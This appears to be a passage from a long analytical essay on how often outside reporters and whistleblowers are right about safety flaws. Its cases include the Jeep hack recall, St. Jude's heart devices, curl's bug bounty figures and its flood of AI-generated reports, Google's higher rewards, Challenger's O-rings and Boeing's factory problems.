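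Fiat Chrysler had approved a free update a week before the Wired article appeared, and it first said it would contact the owners of 471,000 vehicles. NHTSA then asked for a formal recall, and two days later the company recalled about 1.4 million. The company was in a poor position to refuse because it faced penalties for delaying other recalls. It still maintained that the flaw was not legally a defect. By July 2017 it had dealt with 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

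No accident led to this recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened the agency's own inquiry, lists one public demonstration by computer security experts and no complaints, crashes or injuries. Nader had spent years arguing about the Corvair with crash records and test reports, whereas Miller and Valasek got a recall within days through a demonstration. Because there had been no accidents, nobody can show that the recall prevented any.

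An earlier case suggests that publicity made a difference. CERT/CC noted that academic researchers had documented similar remote attacks in 2011. The researchers told the manufacturer privately and did not name the car in their paper. Wired later identified the manufacturer as General Motors and reported that fully protecting the affected cars took almost five years.

American lawmakers did less than the regulator. Two senators introduced a bill on vehicle cybersecurity in the week of the recall, but Congress never passed it. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is voluntary guidance. The binding rules came from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to get approval for how they manage cybersecurity risks. The regulation first took effect in January 2021, and in Europe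 it has covered new types of vehicle since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. The Jeep demonstration made such rules easier to argue for, but regulators might well have written them anyway as more cars went online.

### St. Jude's heart devices

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report alleging that hackers could disable pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. The research came from MedSec, a small security company that had not approached St. Jude first. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if their price fell. It paid MedSec a fee and a percentage of any profit, according to The Fiscal Times. Fortune (2016) described the arrangement as highly unusual. St. Jude was about to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion, and Muddy Waters believed the report could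 stop the sale.

Within days, researchers at the University of Michigan tested one of Muddy Waters' most alarming claims, that a set of error messages was evidence of a successful "crash attack" on a defibrillator. The team said in the university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) that it had reproduced the messages, but that the same ones appear when the device is not properly plugged in. Kevin Fu, who led the university's centre for medical device security, told the Star Tribune (*Outside research team questions St. Jude hacking claims*) that the team had not found any "clinically relevant outcomes". He called the Muddy Waters report inconclusive but did not call it false. Fortune reported that St. Jude sued on 7 September, accusing Muddy Waters and MedSec of trying to profit by frightening patients and of avoiding the established channels for reporting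 flaws.

The FDA then confirmed real flaws. In January 2017 it warned about the transmitter that patients keep at home to relay data from their implants. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited MedSec with finding the problem and judged that only a highly skilled attacker could exploit it. The FDA advised patients to keep using the transmitter because its benefits outweighed the risk (Fortune, 2017). In August 2017 Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, released a fix for flaws in the pacemakers themselves, and CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* again credited MedSec. About 465,000 Americans had an affected pacemaker. Each device needed a three-minute update at a clinic, and there were no known cases of harm (American Hospital Association, 2017).

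The FDA also criticised how St. Jude had handled warnings. In a 2017 letter to Abbott, it found that St. Jude had broken its own procedures when evaluating the August report. St. Jude had also commissioned a security analysis in 2014 and then left the findings out of its risk assessments, according to Walker, in *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*. Like Fiat Chrysler, it had paid someone to look for problems and had not done enough about the results.

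MedSec was right that the devices had serious flaws, even though the Michigan team found its evidence for the crash attack inadequate. The letter also makes MedSec's decision to go public easier to defend, since St. Jude might have mishandled a private report too. But the decision meant that patients knew about alleged flaws in the transmitter for more than four months before there was a fix, and about those in the pacemakers for a year. A short-seller's partner also has a reason to exaggerate, because an alarming claim is profitable for as long as investors believe it.

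### Codes that outsiders invented, and codes that failed

Outsiders have a more mixed record when they design security systems than when they attack them. Their greatest success is public-key cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, and secret government agencies did most of the serious research on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even while an eavesdropper listens.

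This example of the method uses numbers far smaller than anyone would use in practice. Anna and Ben publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. Anna secretly chooses 3, works out 2³ = 8 and sends Ben the 8. Ben secretly chooses 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends Anna the remainder, 5. Anna then works out 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Ben works out 8⁴ = 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4. They now share the key 4, which neither of them sent. The eavesdropper knows 2, 11, 8 and 5 and has to work backwards to one of the secret powers. This takes seconds here, but for well-chosen numbers of more than 600 digits, nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer.

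Diffie and Hellman were outsiders only to the intelligence agencies, since Hellman was a professor of electrical engineering. Ralph Merkle, who had a similar idea as a student in 1974, was closer to an amateur. His teacher did not see the point of his project, and a journal initially rejected his paper. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had discovered the main ideas first, between 1970 and 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. The outsiders' work was more useful because other people could read, test and build on it.

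Any mathematician could verify that Anna and Ben end up with the same number. Verifying that a code is secure is much harder, because no test can show that nobody will ever break it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long warned amateurs that anyone can invent a code they cannot break themselves. An inventor who fails to break their own code may simply lack skill at breaking codes.

Experienced cryptographers also design systems that others break. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published another public-key system, and Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the basic version. Adi Shamir, a leading cryptographer, broke it in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for a stronger version, which Ernest Brickell broke in 1984. Companies that keep their ciphers secret miss this kind of criticism. The chip in London's Oyster travel cards relied on a secret home-made cipher, which academic researchers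 reconstructed and broke in 2008.

Cryptographers receive more home-made ciphers than they have time to break. Schneier advises newcomers to break other people's published ciphers first, since few experts will examine a design by someone who has never done so. This puts the burden of proof on the claimant, as the American patent office does when it demands a working model of a perpetual motion machine. Schneier's test is also fairer to outsiders than asking for a degree or a job title, because anyone can study a published cipher.

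### Whether researchers can be prosecuted

The maker of the Oyster chip asked a Dutch court to stop the researchers from publishing, and the judge refused. In 2013 an English judge sided with Volkswagen and blocked a paper about another secret cipher, used in a chip that prevents thieves from starting a car. The researchers had told the chip's maker about the weakness months earlier. They published the paper in 2015 with one sentence removed.

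American researchers have two federal laws to worry about. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and allows companies to sue. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted software. After the Jeep demonstration, FCA US's *Statement* (2015) warned that remote manipulation of a vehicle, "if unauthorized, constitutes criminal action". Miller told Krisher that he did not think the company meant him and Valasek, because they had hacked a vehicle they owned. Owning the vehicle is a good defence under the 1986 Act, but the 1998 Act applies even to devices that researchers own.

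The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from the copyright law. An exemption for security research on cars and medical implants took effect in October 2016, too late for the work on the Jeep and St. Jude's devices. In 2018 the Librarian extended it to other kinds of devices. The current version expires in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews it. It allows researchers to bypass a digital lock, but not to distribute tools for doing so.

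The risk of prosecution under the 1986 Act has also fallen. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not break the Act by looking it up for an improper reason. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, the researcher must try to avoid harming anyone, and the results must be used mainly to make people safer.

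This policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it without Congress's approval. It also might not have protected the researchers in either of the two cases. Miller and Valasek interfered with a Jeep on a public highway, which is hard to describe as trying to avoid harm. A prosecutor could argue that MedSec's main purpose was to make money from a falling share price.

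Some companies therefore promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of their bug bounty. Akgul and colleagues surveyed 159 bug hunters and found that these promises mattered to them, although their biggest complaints were unresponsive companies and disputes over reports. The survey may well understate how much the law deters people. Most respondents probably came from a list of researchers already credited with a public bug report, so it would have missed anyone too worried about a lawsuit to start.

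## Records of reporting channels: how many outside reports are right

Case histories usually cover outsiders who were right, such as the researchers who hacked the Jeep, and leave out people who reported flaws that did not exist. The records of a reporting channel can include both, so they can be used to calculate the share of reports that were confirmed.

The curl project, which develops a free program for transferring data over the internet, has published its figures for years. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. A small team checks the security reports, and some of its members have only a few hours a week for curl.

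### What it costs to find one real flaw

If reviewers spend an average of c hours on each report and a fraction p of reports are confirmed, they read an average of 1/p reports to find one real flaw, which takes c/p hours. At three hours a report, each real flaw takes 3/0.15 = 20 hours to find when the confirmed rate is 15 percent, and 60 hours when it is 5 percent. At the lower rate, 57 of the 60 hours are spent on reports that turn out to be wrong.

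According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, usually for 30 minutes but sometimes for up to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If 5 percent of reports were confirmed, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours on triage for every real flaw.

The time each report takes can also change. Stenberg's team used to recognise rubbish reports at a glance. In December 2023 someone reported that curl could write more data into memory than it had set aside space for. The report was in good English and included a proposed repair. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the problem, then questioned the reporter for much of the day before concluding that the flaw was probably an AI hallucination. If false reports become more common and more convincing, the two effects multiply. A team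 that goes from one hour per report with 15 percent correct to two hours per report with 5 percent correct spends six times as long for each real flaw.

Whether a field can check every outside report depends on how long each check takes, as well as on the share of reports that are confirmed. American health agencies confirmed 13 percent of the cancer increases that communities suspected, which is close to curl's usual rate. But investigating a town takes far longer than reading a piece of code, so the agencies have much more reason to screen inquiries first.

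### From good reports to bad ones, and back

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. By January 2026 the bounty had produced 87 confirmed flaws for just over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. The table combines the figures that Stenberg gave over the years with his count for spring 2026 in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The first two periods overlap.

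| Period | Reports | Confirmed flaws | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 | 13 percent |
| Start of the bounty to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 64 | 15 percent |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Not given | Below 5 percent |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | Not given | 15 to 16 percent |

Most reports were wrong even in the good years. Two-thirds of the first 415 described neither a bug nor a security flaw, and another 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar.

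The rate fell sharply in 2025 as people began asking AI chatbots to find flaws and forwarding the answers. In May 2025 one reporter described an attack on curl in detail and included output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function named in the report did not exist in curl. Stenberg calls such reports "AI slop". They made up about 20 percent of submissions in the first half of 2025, too few to explain the drop, since without them the confirmed rate would have risen only from 5 to about 6 percent. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better.

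Penalties did little to reduce invalid reports. HackerOne lowers the reputation score of people who submit them, but those people can open new accounts. curl added a question about AI use to its form, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting that they had used it. Others suggested a fee for each submission, refundable if the flaw was real, which would have shifted some of the cost of triage to reporters. Stenberg objected that a fee would also deter some people with genuine findings and that handling international payments is a burden.

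The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026. It also moved its reports to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but could not publish rejected reports there. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By April the share of reports confirmed was back to its old level, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

HackerOne's count omits some of what outsiders found. A confirmed rate covers only one channel, and the best reporters may use another. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, while a stream of good reports also came in, some by email (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*).

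### Why the reports improved

Within a few weeks, curl ended its rewards and changed platforms twice, and AI tools got better at finding flaws. When someone online asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Good evidence supports this explanation. In December 2025, when curl was still paying rewards, AI tools had found all three confirmed flaws then awaiting publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. In a poll Stenberg ran in April 2026, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same rise in the number and quality of reports. It is unlikely that all these projects had just stopped paying rewards. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed nothing unusual had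 less reason to answer it.

The evidence about rewards is mixed. Four days after curl's rewards ended, Stenberg wrote that the change "may not make much difference". By the end of February curl was receiving far fewer reports, but it had moved to GitHub at the same time, and some reporters may not have known where to send them. Brockmeier describes a maintainer whose project received 600 percent more reports although it had never offered a bounty, so people will send bad reports even with no prospect of payment.

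Bounties also cannot fully explain why curl's report numbers rose sharply in 2025. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and their numbers stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspected that the rewards were a large part of the problem, but he left open why curl differed from the other projects.

Data from a single project cannot separate these causes, because everything changed at once. Researchers would need to compare several projects over the same months, including some that kept their rewards and some that dropped them. If the confirmed rate rose equally in both groups, better tools would be the likely cause. Even this comparison would be imperfect, since the projects most likely to drop rewards are those with the worst reports. On the existing evidence, better tools probably account for most of the improvement,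 and ending the rewards may have helped by discouraging people hoping for easy money.

### What happened when Google paid more

Google's change to its rewards was easier to study. In July 2024 it raised the maximum payment in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most important systems, but did not change payments for flaws in the least important ones. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 confirmed vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. It compared these with 367 vulnerabilities from 199 people in two other Google programs that had not changed their advertised rewards.

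| | Vulnerabilities per month, before | Vulnerabilities per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main program, all | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Main program, high or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Main program, exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |
| Comparison programs, all | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 |

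The clearest increase was in reported flaws affecting the most important systems. Google received about three more of these a month, and their share of all vulnerabilities rose from roughly 1 percent to 7 percent. The comparison programs had no significant increase in such flaws.

The evidence for an increase in the total is weaker. The monthly average rose by 37 percent, but when Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, the result was compatible with no effect. Google also started a separate bounty program for its cloud products that October, which may have attracted attention by itself. Without the cloud vulnerabilities, the total did not rise, though the gains in the most important systems and in exceptionally good reports remained.

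Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly people responded to money, by dividing the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities by the percentage change in the average reward. The result was 0.21 for all vulnerabilities and 1.34 for the exceptionally good reports. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 5.39. Both ratios are hard to interpret because the average reward depends on what people find as well as what the company offers. In the comparison programs, the average reward rose by 76 percent although the advertised rewards stayed the same.

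Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough estimate of Google's monthly payments, which rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional vulnerability cost about $11,500. That price was reasonable only if the extra flaws were serious, as many of them were.

The number of first-time reporters each month stayed about the same after Google raised its rewards, and most newcomers never found a confirmed flaw. But a small group of those who arrived after the increase were unusually productive in their first six months, and they had not moved over from Google's other programs. Existing participants also found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to higher pay, while people who come across a flaw while using a product would report it anyway. If so, the higher rewards bought Google more work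 from skilled outsiders but had little effect on amateurs.

The study's main limit for estimating how often outsiders are right is that its data contain only confirmed vulnerabilities. Most reports to Google do not lead to one, and the study does not show whether higher rewards also attracted more bad reports. It covers only six months after the change in rewards, although a difficult flaw can take months to find. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change in rival companies' rewards in that period, but they could not check every company or the brokers who buy flaws for secret use. They also could not tell whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws. All of them worked at Google, and the data are private.

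### Why reviewers reject reports

A public archive of reports can make outsiders look far more reliable than they are. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,942 reports from 316 programs on HackerOne, and reviewers had accepted 86 percent of them. That figure is so much higher than curl's because companies and reporters choose which reports to make public, so it cannot serve as a confirmed rate. The 1,400 rejected reports can still be studied to learn what was wrong with them.

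Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection in the most common category, which covers reports that a system reveals information it should keep private. Some reporters described problems that nobody could reproduce. Others had found information that was already public, or a feature that worked as its designers intended. Reviewers also rejected real problems if the risk was too small, if the fault lay in another company's software, or if the program's rules excluded the system. One reporter correctly showed that a website exposed the location of its files, but the reviewer closed the report because the program didn't cover that site.

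An unconfirmed report is not always wrong. In 2022 someone found that a malicious server could trap curl in an endless loop. Stenberg agreed that this was an annoying bug but refused to call it a vulnerability, because it seriously affected only applications that already allowed a transfer to run forever. The reporter disagreed. The confirmed rate depends on what reviewers count as a vulnerability, which they can change.

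In November 2026 curl received 45 suspected vulnerabilities from the AI company Anthropic, which had scanned the code with a new service at the project's request. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the team confirmed five of them, or 11 percent, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. The scanner found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases but exaggerated the danger in most of them, so the share of reports that were right depends heavily on whether ordinary bugs count. The team had also recently stopped counting far-fetched problems as vulnerabilities, so the 11 percent is not strictly comparable with the rate in spring.

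Specialists who review code with AI produce similar lists. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl and reported 22 issues. A week later the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). So a low confirmation rate is weak evidence that the person reporting is incompetent.

Reviewers may also judge a report partly by who sent it. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation score got the better result in 60 percent of the pairs, and the reporter with the lower score did in 25 percent. The scores were equal in the rest. Favouritism could explain this, but an accepted report adds seven points to the reporter's score, so some of the higher scores may result from the decisions. The reports in a pair could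 also concern different companies with different rules. In one pair, a company accepted one report and a project rejected the other, though the two demonstrations were almost the same.

Judging reports by the reporter's reputation can be sensible when reviewers have little time, since a record of good reports is evidence about the next one. But it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and most people who report flaws to curl have never sent the project anything before.

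Bounty platforms are now building AI filters to reduce reviewers' work, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In 2025 tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5, since superseded, recognised 91 percent of valid reports but only 28 percent of invalid ones. A filter that lets through most invalid reports saves reviewers little time. For reports about exposed information, giving the model similar past reports and the reasons for any rejections raised the share of invalid reports it recognised from 29 to 86 percent. Newer models may do better, but this result suggests that much of what a reviewer knows is about past decisions and is not in the report.

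### What reporters complain about

Akgul and colleagues first asked 56 bug hunters, the people who send these reports, to list what made the work difficult. Thirty mentioned slow or missing replies, and 26 mentioned disappointing decisions, such as a company rating a flaw as less serious than they had. These were also the main complaints in the larger survey that followed, where legal threats ranked fifteenth out of 16.

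Duplicate reports are another source of frustration. When several people find the same flaw, the company usually pays only one of them, however much work the others did. Duplicates also add to the company's triage work because, although they are correct, they reveal nothing new.

The hunters ranked money as the greatest benefit of bug bounties, closely followed by the chance to learn, and ranked reputation near the bottom. In interviews, eight of 24 said something else mattered more than money. This may help explain why curl kept receiving good reports after it stopped paying for them.

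### Too many true reports

The return of good reports gave the curl team more work. In the first half of 2025 the team received about two reports a week, and 5 percent were real, or one real flaw every ten weeks. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one report a day. At seven reports a week and a confirmed rate of 15 percent, it would find about one real flaw a week. If each report took three hours to triage, the time spent per real flaw would fall from 60 hours to 20, but the team's total would rise from 6 hours a week to 21.

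After triage, someone has to write a repair for each real flaw, work out which versions are affected, draft a public warning and discuss it all with the reporter. About 43 percent of the reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which also need repairing. Reporters have become better at proving their claims because AI tools can now write a small program that triggers the flaw. Such a program makes a report quicker to check but speeds up the repair much less.

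By May the team had confirmed twelve flaws for its next release, a record, with half the release cycle still to go. All the flaws it had confirmed in the previous few years were of low or medium severity. Stenberg, who was used to working 50-hour weeks, wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. He could have ignored the reports, but he felt responsible for software that runs on so many devices.

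In July the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the team's best decision in a long while. The members rested and returned to improvements they had neglected. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers, but no new company bought a support contract. He concluded from this that commercial users were not worried. The team had feared a backlog when it reopened in August, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, and one of them was confirmed, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

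After a quiet period, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities on 14 October, including its first high-severity one since 2023. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw with the company's scanner and reported it on 15 September. The flaw could in principle let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, though the conditions were very hard to meet. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. If Tong had found it in early July, the report would have had to wait almost a month.

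Other volunteers had similar trouble. In April 2026 HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, because AI had led to more bug reports than the recipients could sort and resolve, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, hoping that more volunteers will help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives criminals slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The team considered ignoring low-severity flaws but decided against it because the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities lets reporters appeal, so another body could list a flaw that curl had dismissed.

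## Whistleblowers: cases, statistics and legal protection

Whistleblowers already have evidence that few people outside a company can see, such as test results and scrap records. Ralph Nader had to get this kind of evidence from retired engineers. An investigator who knows which documents to ask for can often check a whistleblower's evidence quickly. Whistleblowers also have more to lose than most outsiders, because an employee who reports a hazard to a regulator may lose a career even if the report is right.

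### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger seals

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent each joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill. The rings had to spring outwards in a fraction of a second, or hot gas could escape. Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. A ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

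Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, helped inspect the boosters from a shuttle launch in January 1985. It was the coldest launch so far, with joints at about 53°F, and a large amount of hot gas had blown past an O-ring seal. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had rated the O-rings "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no backup and their failure could kill the crew. In July 1985, after both rings in one joint had eroded on another flight, NASA put a formal constraint on launches. Its booster manager then waived it before each flight.

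In a memo on 31 July, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that the company could lose a shuttle unless it assigned a team to the problem. The team held its first official meeting two weeks later, according to his account for the Online Ethics Center. His boss stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it before the accident.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18°F at the launch site. Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that Thiokol's engineers spent the day persuading their managers to oppose any launch below 53°F. The company gave NASA that advice by telephone that evening. NASA's managers challenged it. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, then returned and approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

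The engineers were right, but their evidence looked weak that night. Seven earlier flights had come back with heat damage to the rings, at joint temperatures from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious temperature trend among them. The trend appears only when the undamaged flights are included, as a pair of plots by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows. All four flights with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250 (35/8,855). Looking only at damaged flights meant selecting on the outcome, which is the same mistake as studying only the outsiders who succeeded.

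Vice describes an argument by Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, that better charts might have stopped the launch. The engineers' defenders reply that the engineers had asked for the data they needed to explain the 1985 damage and never received it. The engineers also had no data from flights anywhere near the expected joint temperature of 26 to 29°F, so even with a perfect chart they would have had to guess what would happen in such cold. I think the more important mistake was about the burden of proof.

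NASA's managers wanted proof that the launch would be unsafe, but the engineers could show only that nobody knew whether it was safe. Waiting for warmer weather would have done far less harm than a failed launch.

Boisjoly had stayed within the chain of command until then. He became a whistleblower afterwards, when he gave the commission his memos. Some people praised him and others condemned him, according to GlobalSpec, and he soon left the company. Thiokol demoted his colleague Allan McDonald, who had told the commission about the engineers' objections. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, which gained a third O-ring and heaters.

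### John Barnett and Boeing's lost parts

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 assembly plant in South Carolina. When a part does not match its approved design, staff are supposed to mark it in red and lock it away until an authorised person decides what to do with it. In January 2017 Barnett complained to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the plant was losing track of such parts. He later testified that managers had given production workers keys to the locked area, that his team had found red-painted scrap on the production line, and that his superiors had told him to close the records of missing parts without finding them.

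The FAA investigated within two months. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), the agency concluded that staff had not followed the approved procedures and that 53 defective parts were known to be lost. Boeing still had 176 records to check, so the total could have been higher. The finding confirmed Barnett's central claim but did not establish that any of the lost parts had ended up in an aircraft, or that managers had ordered anyone to falsify records.

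Barnett also said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Barnett on Why He Won’t Fly on a Boeing 787 Dreamliner* that sharp metal slivers were falling onto electronic equipment, and that the FAA had found slivers in all ten aircraft it inspected after his complaint. He said that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems his team examined did not work. These claims rest on his own account there, so they are less well supported than the claim about lost parts.

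Seven years after the FAA upheld Barnett's complaint, its auditors alleged a similar problem at a different Boeing factory. About 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing Boeing and a supplier after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024. They listed 97 alleged breaches at Boeing, including a lack of control over scrap parts that had left the secure area, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed the blowout on inadequate training, guidance and oversight of Boeing's factory workers. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also criticises the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how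 it removed parts.

Boeing's recent record is mixed. In July 2026 the FAA let the company resume certifying all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft itself, citing eight months of consistent production quality (FAA, 2026). In November the agency ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*).

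Barnett left Boeing in 2017 and filed a retaliation complaint. A judge refused to dismiss it, ruling that he had adequately alleged a hostile work environment, according to Fortune (2024). The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether his allegations were true. The case was unresolved when Barnett died by suicide in March 2024, during a week in which he was giving evidence. His family sued Boeing for wrongful death a year later (Fortune (2025)).

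### When the documents are not enough

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, made a claim that is harder to check. He told the FAA in January 2024 that workers were using excessive force to fit sections of the 787's body together, which could make the material crack with age. Boeing answered that the gaps between sections were no wider than 0.005 inches 99 percent of the time, and that a test simulating 165,000 flights had found no fatigue (Fortune (2024)). The average 787 makes 600 flights a year, so the test represented 275 years of flying. The test is evidence against Salehpour's claim only if the structure Boeing tested had gaps and stresses like those in the aircraft he was worried about.

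Salehpour's lawyer said an FAA investigator had told her that the agency's report was finished. She said she understood that it supported many of his concerns. The FAA had not released the report when AirlineGeeks published *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*. HeraldNet reported that another engineer, John Hart-Smith, disagreed with Salehpour about the danger, although Boeing had sidelined Hart-Smith for his own criticism of the 787. His view deserves some weight because he had little reason to protect Boeing's reputation.

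A later disaster does not necessarily confirm a warning. Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, emailed the head of the 737 program in June 2018 about deteriorating conditions there. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within the next nine months, but investigators mainly blamed flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor. Boeing said that Pierson had met the program's head and had not identified any particular defect. He may have been right about the factory without having predicted the crashes.

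Inside access does not always give a whistleblower conclusive evidence. Salehpour and Barnett both had such access. An investigator could check Barnett's main claim by comparing records with parts on a shelf, but checking Salehpour's required forecasting how a structure would age.

### Who exposes fraud

The best statistics on whistleblowers come from studies of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined reported frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets and identified who exposed each one. According to this early draft, employees exposed 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 percent, and auditors and the media 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, exposed only 6 percent.

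The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered. If employees are especially good at exposing frauds that nobody else would notice, and most of them stay silent, many such frauds will be missing from the sample. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), summarising the draft, points out that several employees at each company must have known something about a fraud that large.

Employees had reason to keep quiet. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This figure probably overstates the average risk of raising a concern, because it leaves out people who stayed anonymous and those whose employer fixed the problem before it became a public scandal, and both groups probably suffered less.

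Most reports never leave the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They measured how actively each company used its system, including how many reports employees made and how much detail they gave. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9 percent fewer significant lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

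Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that a high number of reports is a sign that employees expect managers to listen. If misconduct were the main cause of both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. The result does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and behave better. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that the data came from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems.

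These studies are useful for safety because they show who has access to evidence and what happens to people who use it. They are much less useful for judging how often technical warnings are right. A fraud has already happened, and bank records or emails can often prove it, but Boisjoly was predicting how rubber would behave at a temperature nobody had tried in flight. An engineer can also be right to call a launch reckless even if the rocket survives.

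### How many reports hold up

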